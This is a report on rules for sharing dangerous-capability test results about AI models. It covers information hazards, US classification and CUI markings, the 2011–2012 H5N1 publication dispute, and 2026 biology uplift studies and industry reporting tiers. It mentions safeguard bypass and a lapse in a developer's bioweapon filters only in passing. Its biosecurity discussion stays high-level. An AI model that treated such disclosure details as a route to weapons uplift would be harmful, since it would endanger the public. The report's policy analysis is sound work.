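# Handling Rules for Sensitive Findings About AI Capabilities

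## What a capability finding contains and what a marking controls

AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test advanced AI models to learn whether they could help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or cause other serious harm. A capability finding is a test result that records what a model can do or help a person do. Handling rules for these findings set who may see them, what those people may do with them and how long the limits last. Some rules are law, some are contract terms, and some are customs that a company or laboratory has adopted for itself. Many are older than the models they now cover, because governments wrote them for military secrets and security engineers developed them for software flaws.

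Defenders and attackers can use the same finding. Suppose testers learn that a model can guide people with little training through a hard stage of making a toxin. A health agency can then watch the supplies that stage depends on, and the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, but someone who wants the toxin also learns which model to use. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide for people who test models, that full publication of a misuse test would amount to "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". The ministry also asks evaluators to make openness their default.

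### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as a web search. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to groups with or without access to the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the model rather than to the participants' skill.

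Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six were on biology and seven tried in some way to measure how much a model could help an attacker. The name "uplift" is slightly misleading because it implies that AI helps, and some of these studies find that people do no better with it.

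In the simplest design, the result is the difference between two success rates. If a share *p₁* of the AI group and a share *p₀* of the comparison group finish the task, the uplift is *p₁ − p₀*, and its standard error is √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n₀*), where *n₁* and *n₀* are the sizes of the groups. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants. If they are split evenly and about half of each group succeeds, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 19 percentage points either side of the measured difference. A measured uplift of zero would then be consistent with a model that raises the success rate from 50% to 65%.

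Other problems can't be detected with a formula. A developer may update the model halfway through the study, or people in the comparison group may use an AI tool anyway. Outsiders need to be able to look for these problems to judge whether to believe the result.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom contrasted this idea with a common presumption in favour of knowledge, and thought people easily overlook such risks because they are subtler than physical threats.

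*Types of information hazards* summarises three of Bostrom's categories that are useful for sorting test results. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known".

### The six parts of a finding

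A capability finding has at least six parts that differ a good deal in what they reveal, but people argue about whether to publish "the result" of a test as if it were one thing.

| Part | What it contains | Hazard if public | What a checker learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Whether the model gives real help with a particular harm | Attention | What the testers claim |
| Effect size and uncertainty | The measured uplift, its confidence interval, the number of participants | Attention, mostly slight | Whether the data support the claim |
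| Study design | Who took part, what the comparison group could use, how graders scored, which model version | Slight, unless the task description names a dangerous route | Whether the study measured what it set out to measure |
| Test items and answer keys | The questions or tasks, with correct answers | Data, often severe | Whether the items are relevant and the marking is right |
| Steps where the model helped or failed | Results for each stage of the task | Idea, often severe | Whether the help came at a stage that matters |
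| Elicitation method and transcripts | The prompts, tools and training that bring out the model's full ability, and a record of its replies | Data and idea, often severe | Whether the testers tried hard enough |

The headline and the effect size are the easiest parts of a finding to release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that general details about a model's risks can be public without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated the same risks. That argument is weaker for the first model to cross some threshold, because attackers also learn something new from the headline.

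Withholding a finding's uncertainty is hard to defend on security grounds. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Nobody can build anything from a confidence interval, but without it a reader cannot tell whether a reassuring result comes from a study too small to be reliable.

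Most of the study design is nearly as safe to publish, and leaving it out can seriously mislead readers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes developers who report results only for models with safeguards switched on. These results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone later bypassed its safeguards. One sentence on whether the safeguards were on would help readers interpret the score.

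Evaluators have two reasons to hold back test items. Some items explain how to make a weapon or carry out an attack. Others are harmless but lose their value as tests once published, because they end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends withholding both kinds. Testers can release a harmless item once they retire it, but retiring a hazardous item doesn't make its answer key safe to publish.

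Defenders and attackers want the breakdown by steps most. It shows both a public health planner and an attacker which obstacles a model has removed and which remain. The model's failures can be as sensitive as its successes because they show an attacker which steps to seek human help with.

Capability findings are hardest to check when the elicitation method is secret. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers made a weak attempt, and readers need to know the method to tell which. Under an earlier checklist that *STREAM (ChemBio)* discusses, evaluators should therefore specify their prompting techniques and computing budgets and give baseline scores for comparison. But a good elicitation method also shows people how to get dangerous help from a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on testing for dangerous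 capabilities is of mutual interest, while methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Transcripts are even more sensitive, because they may contain the dangerous material itself.

Evaluators can partly work around this by publishing facts about a restricted item. ISED suggests that they explain how they built and validated a dataset and add descriptive data, perhaps with invented sample questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI tests, also mentions cryptographic commitments, such as the hash of a private study plan. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If testers publish it before the study begins, anyone who later receives the plan can confirm that nobody rewrote it after seeing the results. The hash cannot show whether the plan was good, so someone outside the testing team still has to read the restricted parts. ISED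 accordingly separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight institutions, and the developers who need the details to repair their systems.

### What secrecy costs

Of the 16 studies discussed in interviews by Paskov and colleagues, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of proprietary or security concerns. Published reports also often omit important details of method for safety reasons. The sample is small, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company despite several attempts to recruit more, so company studies may well be less visible than these figures suggest. Someone who reads only the published work gets a skewed picture and doesn't know the direction of the bias.

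A company may sincerely withhold a finding for safety reasons, but the public cannot tell whether its motive is protective or proprietary unless a third party has seen the finding. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much AI developers reveal, found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It attributes this to commercial incentives, since good capability scores help to sell a model, while a report on risks could increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed any evaluation of how well their mitigations worked.

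Governments also have this problem, called over-classification, when they keep information secret, or restrict it more tightly, without a sufficient security reason. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on releasing secrets, lists over-classification among its focuses in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). At a public panel in November 2025, the board's leaders discussed how chronic over-classification slows intelligence sharing while threats from other states are growing. Similar delays in sharing AI findings would affect hospitals, network operators and the developers of other models with the same weakness, among others.

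### Audience, use and duration

A handling rule can set who may receive information, what they may do with it, and how long these limits last. People usually think of the first. A rule may name individuals or a category such as federal employees, or use a colour label of the kind cybersecurity teams put on shared reports. Limits on use apply to people who already have the information. For example, they may be allowed to read a finding but not quote it or act on it. Both kinds of limit can end on a set date or at an event, such as the repair of a flaw.

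A rule that names only an audience sets no limit on how those people use the finding or how long it stays restricted. A rival company on the approved list could use the finding to improve its own product, and a harmless result could stay restricted long after the model has gone out of service. The six parts also go out of date at different rates. A headline describes one version of one model, which developers soon replace, but replacing the model does not make a correct answer about a pathogen out of date.

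### How the US government classifies information

The US system for national security secrets sets limits of all three kinds. President Barack Obama gave it its present form in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force in late 2026. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, named the order as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO also relied on it in a September notice (2026), and ISOO's list of notices, which has entries into November, includes none announcing a successor.

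The order has three levels, and an official chooses between them by the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official may not classify, and if the doubt is about the level, the lower level applies. The information must also fall into a listed category, and several would fit a capability finding: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.

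Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president has designated, and officials with written delegated authority may make the original decision to classify information. Everyone else who copies or summarises classified material carries its markings forward. If a contractor without this authority, such as a laboratory testing a model for an agency, produces a result that seems to need classification, it must protect the result and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal something harmful, which matters when a finding is published in pieces.

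The order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of the law, prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or restrain competition. Formally, then, an agency may not classify a test result to spare a developer bad press.

To see classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A person has a need to know a particular piece of information if they require it to carry out or assist a lawful government function. A general with the highest clearance but no part in AI policy would not qualify to see a classified finding about AI capabilities. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may authorise disclosure to people who do not meet these conditions.

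When classifying information, the official sets a date or event on which secrecy ends. If no earlier date is possible, the default is 10 years, which the official may extend to 25. Exceptions to these limits include the identities of human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is a long time for a statement about an AI model. The order allows the official to choose a much earlier event, such as the release of a safeguard, but the official has to think of it when classifying.

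### NOFORN and ORCON

A handling caveat is a marking that narrows access further than the level does. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines the two best-known caveats in separate guidance documents with the same main title.

NOFORN means "not releasable to foreign nationals". The foreign-release document in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* says the marking bars disclosure in any form to foreign governments, international organisations and other foreign entities unless the originating agency consents. It is the most restrictive foreign-release marking. REL TO lists the countries that may receive the information, and DISPLAY ONLY lets foreign recipients see it without keeping a copy. DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, a US defence department page on unclassified material, adds that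 permanent residents with green cards cannot have access. An AI company that received a NOFORN finding would have to keep it from every employee without US citizenship, possibly including the engineers who built the relevant safeguard. Government testers in allied countries could not see it without the originator's consent.

ORCON, "originator controlled", limits both the sharing and the use of information. Ordinarily, one agency may pass classified information to another without asking the agency that produced it, as long as the recipients meet the access conditions. Under the originator control document in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, recipients need the originator's advance permission to share ORCON information beyond the original recipients and their own organisations, or to take investigative, operational or legal action on it. The originator has three days to review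 a request to share further and should generally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent.

Cybersecurity vulnerability assessments are among the kinds of intelligence that may be marked ORCON. Under the guidance, originators should also separate the substance of a report from its sources and methods, so that a sanitized version can be shared more widely. If a capability finding were handled this way, many readers would get the headline result and its interval, but only a few would get the elicitation method.

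### Controlled Unclassified Information

Agencies cannot mark unclassified information ORCON. For sensitive material below the Confidential level, the government uses Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a system President Obama created by another order in 2010. Before that, the executive branch used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016).

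Information is CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control it. The test for access is looser than need-to-know. Sharing should further a "lawful Government purpose", which the federal rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016), defines as any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal powers or those of outside bodies such as local police. Agencies can restrict access further only with approved markings, which the National Archives' *Limited Dissemination Controls* lists. These include NOFORN, FED ONLY for federal employees, FEDCON for employees and contractors, and DL ONLY for the people on an attached list. The Archives treats unnecessary restriction as contrary to the programme's goals. ISOO's September notice requires all CUI to have a date or event for lifting its controls.

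Neither classification nor the CUI rule normally covers a finding that a private company produces for itself and keeps on its own machines. Classification under the 2009 order requires that the government own the information, control it, or have had it produced. The CUI rule excludes information that a private body holds in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was made for one. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because a separate statute treats it as secret whoever produces it. For other findings, the government needs the company's agreement, through a contract or a joint test. Without that agreement, the company decides who sees the results of its own uplift study.

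## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government tried to share the conclusions of two unclassified biology papers with everyone and their methods only with people who needed them. ORCON guidance recommends roughly the same treatment for intelligence reports. The government dropped the plan four months later, and many of the plan's problems had little to do with virology.

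### The experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from one person to another, but it is very deadly. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Scientists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

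The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could be altered to spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both groups genetically altered the virus and got it to spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. They used ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and a human strain, did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself, and the resulting virus spread less easily than seasonal flu.

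Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, in dramatic terms that caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials. Kawaoka had submitted a manuscript to *Nature*, and Fouchier one to *Science*. Ehrlich recounts in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. HHS turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that could be misused. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

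### The December recommendation

The NSABB, which had no power over journals, recommended that they publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In 2005 it had supported open publication of papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus. In an article in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members said they were unanimous and called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but that publishing the details could help someone cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918.

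Some health officials would need the details too, because laboratories that monitor flu in birds and people would have to know which mutations to look for. HHS therefore promised a secure channel through which people with a legitimate need could obtain the withheld parts. The journals' editors agreed to consider redaction only if such a channel existed, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), but nobody had built one.

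### Why nobody built the channel

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and discussed how to share the removed details with a limited group. Someone would have to run the system, set the conditions for access, send the details securely and take responsibility for any leak. The participants concluded that nobody could make these arrangements quickly enough. They also doubted that redaction would hide much, since the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

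NSABB member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency wanted the job. Choosing the recipients was just as awkward, because flu research relies on virus samples from many countries. In 2011 WHO's members had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of this agreement and become less willing to send samples. Limiting the results to American and allied laboratories would have excluded some of the laboratories closest to the outbreaks, and including those would have required many governments to keep the results secret.

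Export-control law made limited distribution harder. These laws restrict the transfer abroad of goods and technical information that could be used in weapons, and in the United States they can also cover sharing such information with a foreign colleague in the same building. Basic research is exempt only if researchers share it openly, so the two groups lost the exemption when they agreed to limited distribution. GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that international experts at the NSABB's second meeting could read the new manuscripts only under US and Dutch licences, on paper copies that they had to return. Foreign laboratories on a need-to-know list might also have needed licences.

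Freedom-of-information law created the opposite problem. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that a federal agency must release unclassified records on request unless an exemption applies, even if the government does not own the information. An agency that stored the withheld methods in order to distribute them might therefore have had to give them to a journalist who requested them. The law does not require an agency to obtain records that only the researchers hold. Participants' accounts from 2012 are clearer about export control than about how much freedom-of-information law influenced officials.

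Classification would have protected the methods from information requests, but it was a poor fit for these papers. Under a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan, the government either leaves basic research open or classifies it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) calls classification impractical in this case because the researchers had worked in an unclassified setting. Imperiale and Casadevall both served on the NSABB during the dispute.

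### The March reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification.

Fouchier had since clarified that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, not when they caught it through the air. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought recent field data made the mutations more useful for surveillance, and that withholding them could harm cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the data soon, and worried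 that attention to these mutations would distract from others.

Members have given different accounts of the meeting. According to GBH, Michael Imperiale said officials had told the board that a system for sharing the details with only some people was impossible, which left full publication or none. The board's November report says officials were still exploring such a system. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that another member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the meeting was stacked in favour of publication. The unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper suggests that the scientific evidence mattered a good deal. The lack of a middle option may well have decided some votes on Fouchier's paper.

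HHS accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both the majority and the minority still urged the government to build a need-to-know channel for future cases.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. The US debate had surprised the government, which saw an export licence as the only tool available to it, according to a presentation on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). European Union export rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption applied. At other times, though, he had described the work as a search for ways to prevent bird flu or make vaccines.

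Fouchier first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported a ministry spokeswoman's comment that this could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus went to court over the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, partly on the basis of a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, holding that there had been no case to decide because Erasmus had received its licence. The appeal court did not rule on whether the work was basic research or whether the state may demand a licence for a manuscript.

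Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that people generally assumed the licence rule was still in force, and that a scientist who objected to it should sue before applying for a licence. Van der Bruggen also pointed out that an author might not formally need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though its articles would reach the rest of the world within minutes or days. Export control depends on whether information crosses a border, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the information is.

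### How the arguments held up

Supporters of redaction stressed the worst-case scenarios, which Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, called "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. But the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* that the findings enabled nothing except more experiments, and that unknown scientists often do the best ones. Such scientists would be the least likely to appear on a need-to-know list.

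Later events have not settled the main dispute. Imperiale and Casadevall noted in 2018 that fear of bioterrorism had faded as years passed without new attacks, but a few years without an attack are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. They also reported that supporters of such experiments still said the data help surveillance, while opponents still said the danger outweighs any gain.

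There is better evidence that secrecy slows checking. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because the available antisera seemed not to work against it. Later research showed that they did work. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the decision responsible given the apparent threat, but point out that other scientists could not verify the finding or start on countermeasures without the sequence. Secrecy also harmed the NSABB. According to Ehrlich, leaks and mistaken reports damaged its credibility, and members could not correct them without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

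### US policy since 2012

The government's main response was to review research earlier. NIH had not known about the worrying results until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. A policy of March 2012 told agencies to check the research they fund for seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins, and to agree with researchers on plans to reduce the risks. Under such a plan, an agency may influence how and when researchers publish. If that is not enough, it may request voluntary redaction, classify the work or end the funding. According to the National Academies, no agency had reported using redaction under the policy by 2017.

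In its November 2012 report, the NSABB proposed four signs that researchers should consider restricting an H5N1 result:

- It involves a virus with greater transmissibility, severity or similar traits that could cause substantial harm to populations.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing, weak or in short supply.
- Misuse would take little further information and only readily accessible skills and materials.

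The board did not require all four, and it accepted that a result might need only a delay until countermeasures were ready.

Journals have mostly continued to publish. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told a National Academies committee in 2016 that the journal had decided not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 it sought technical assessments of six papers that raised such concerns and rejected none because of the risk. Editors and reviewers also eventually favoured publication in disputes over the 1918 virus, another bird flu strain and horsepox, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

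Concern then shifted to laboratory accidents. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new properties. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and issued guidance on reviewing such projects before funding them. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy to replace the earlier rules a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and calling for a new policy within 120 days.

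The need-to-know channel has not been set up. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends secure platforms with tiered access.

### What carries over to AI findings

An AI company that removes its elicitation method from a public report is in much the same position as HHS was in December 2011. Outside experts who need the method will have no way to get it unless someone already holds it securely and has rules for who may read it. Export controls may also apply if a finding includes technical details about a listed pathogen. Deciding not to publish could remove the basic-research exemption just when the company wants to consult a foreign laboratory.

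The largest difference is how long the information stays useful. Someone with the right laboratory can still follow the methods in the 2012 papers, but the headline of an AI finding goes out of date with the model it describes. An elicitation technique lasts longer if it also works on later models. If a developer has released the model's weights, the files anyone can use to run it, even the headline can stay relevant for years because nobody can recall every copy.

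Unlike virologists, developers of hosted models can also strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, sometimes within days, so a short delay in publishing is easier to justify than it was for H5N1. But outsiders who can use the model may discover the same ability themselves, without a high-containment laboratory or the testers' notes. Keeping the main finding secret may therefore protect people only briefly, and the developer has to use that time to fix the model.

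## What developers publish and withhold from biological tests

With every major release, people who test AI models on biology face much the same choice as the NSABB did in 2011. Three reports from the first half of 2026 show how they usually decide. A laboratory group, a data company working with a biosecurity organisation, and an AI developer each published a main result and withheld the most detailed records.

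### Three uplift studies

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and gave participants no instructions on method. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

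Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

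The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The headline "no significant difference" is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the models were safe.

AI made far more difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models answered correctly over 17% of the time, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper describes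 this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The success rate with AI was about three and a half times as high. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

Only ten of the study's 57 participants, most without a science background, answered the six written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 usually did one programming task each. On the longest task the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet group (0.534 against 0.582), possibly because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. These details help a reader see that the two studies do not contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could answer questions and write code, while Active Site measured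 whether they could do the physical work.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a notable capability.

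These groups are small, and the company warns that different trial conditions may explain some of the differences. In a previous trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 errors. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Their lower error count is probably due to noise or the extra day.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The company calls this an uplift trial, but it compares the results with those of earlier models and does not describe a group that worked without AI.

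### Which parts the reports left out

The table sorts what each report released into the six parts of a finding.

| Part of the finding | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect size and uncertainty | Yes, with intervals | Yes, with intervals | Averages and group sizes |
| Study design | Yes, with the registered plan and analysis code | Yes | In outline |
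| Test items and answer keys | Tasks and pass marks | Descriptions of the tests, but not the private questions | Description of the task, but not the scoring rubric |
| Steps where the model helped or failed | Yes, for 22 steps | Scores for each test | Total errors and general weaknesses |
| Elicitation method and transcripts | Models and participants' training, but no transcripts | Models and tools, but no transcripts | Tools and time limits, but no transcripts |

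Zhang and colleagues give the fullest explanation of what they published and withheld. They call their headline a potential attention hazard because people could learn from it that novices with AI can match experts. They published it anyway, arguing that concealment would hold back governance, training and access controls. They left out operational detail that could help someone misuse biology, and participants had to agree not to share the test questions.

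Active Site asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing the study, and the board authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had one representative on the board. The paper links to the registered plan and the code, but its data statement does not mention the transcripts.

Anthropic says it dropped several automated tests from the card because an earlier model had already scored about as high as they could measure, and another because of faults in its specifications and scoring. It gives no reason for leaving the rubric out of its account of the protocol trial, but publishing the rubric would be hazardous because readers could use its list of 18 errors that ruin a procedure to learn what to get right.

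The missing transcripts proved important. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the Active Site transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then join them in the laboratory.

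The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them (21%) made the right product, which suggested that novices mostly lacked practical skill. But many participants had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used a wrong combination, and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

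A better model will help novices who failed because the model gave bad advice, but it may not help them much if they failed for lack of practical skill. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced wrong sequences, but without the transcripts outsiders could not tell how many failures this might explain. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The public waited almost nine months for a correction that matters for judging how dangerous later models might be. Because the materials were harmless, there was less reason to withhold these transcripts than in a test with a real pathogen.

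### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body through which leading AI developers share safety information, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The guide reflects preliminary thinking among the FMF's member companies. It sorts information about these evaluations into three tiers and recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. The FMF expects some items to change tier depending on the test results.

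| Tier | Audience | Items with a fixed tier | Items whose tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, methods and results for public benchmarks, participant profile, study limitations | Models tested, task examples, analysis methodology, key findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed analysis of results, high-level model enhancements |
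| 3 | Those who must act on the information | Training data, private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

**Tier 1** should let outsiders judge a study without learning how to repeat the dangerous part. For a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the FMF wants one sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Reports on studies with human participants should give the participants' expertise and results. Reports should also discuss statistical power, the chance that a study of that size would detect a real effect.

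Four items in this tier can be moved, each under its own condition. A report should normally name the model, unless that would draw attention to one that is both especially good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. The FMF accepts naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk. Sample tasks stay public if they are harmless. The method of analysis moves to Tier 2 if it would identify abilities useful for misuse. Findings that point to an exploitable weakness should stay unpublished until the developer has fixed it.

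The division between fixed and movable items is looser than the table suggests. Footnotes in the guide let evaluators keep the exact field of biology private, or describe participants only in general terms, if the results make those details sensitive. In effect, how much evaluators disclose about ten of the 18 items can depend on the results.

**Tier 2** information goes to government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers and outside organisations that help run tests. It includes fully specified threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. The FMF would keep even these mostly private for the gravest threats, and it says the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or be kept private. Active Site published its plan and code even though the FMF was one of the two funders on its advisory board. The trial's harmless materials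 probably made that easier.

Many of the FMF's experts wanted developers to publicly disclose elicitation, which the guide calls "model enhancements", but there was not enough agreement to put it in Tier 1. The guide suggests publishing the effort spent on elicitation, for example in hours, or general principles such as whether the model could use tools.

Even limited disclosure helps outsiders evaluate a test. Anthropic publishes the time and computing limits for a test in which models design genetic sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, uses these limits to estimate that human competitors had two to ten times more resources than the model. If the estimate is right, the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. The argument required no hazardous information.

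Tier 3 covers information that the FMF would not share even within trusted networks. It should go only to those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security agencies. A specific vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Anthropic followed roughly this pattern in handling a serious lapse of its own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological filters did not cover its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the failure on 14 August, about four months after the gap closed, and reported finding no clearly concerning misuse.

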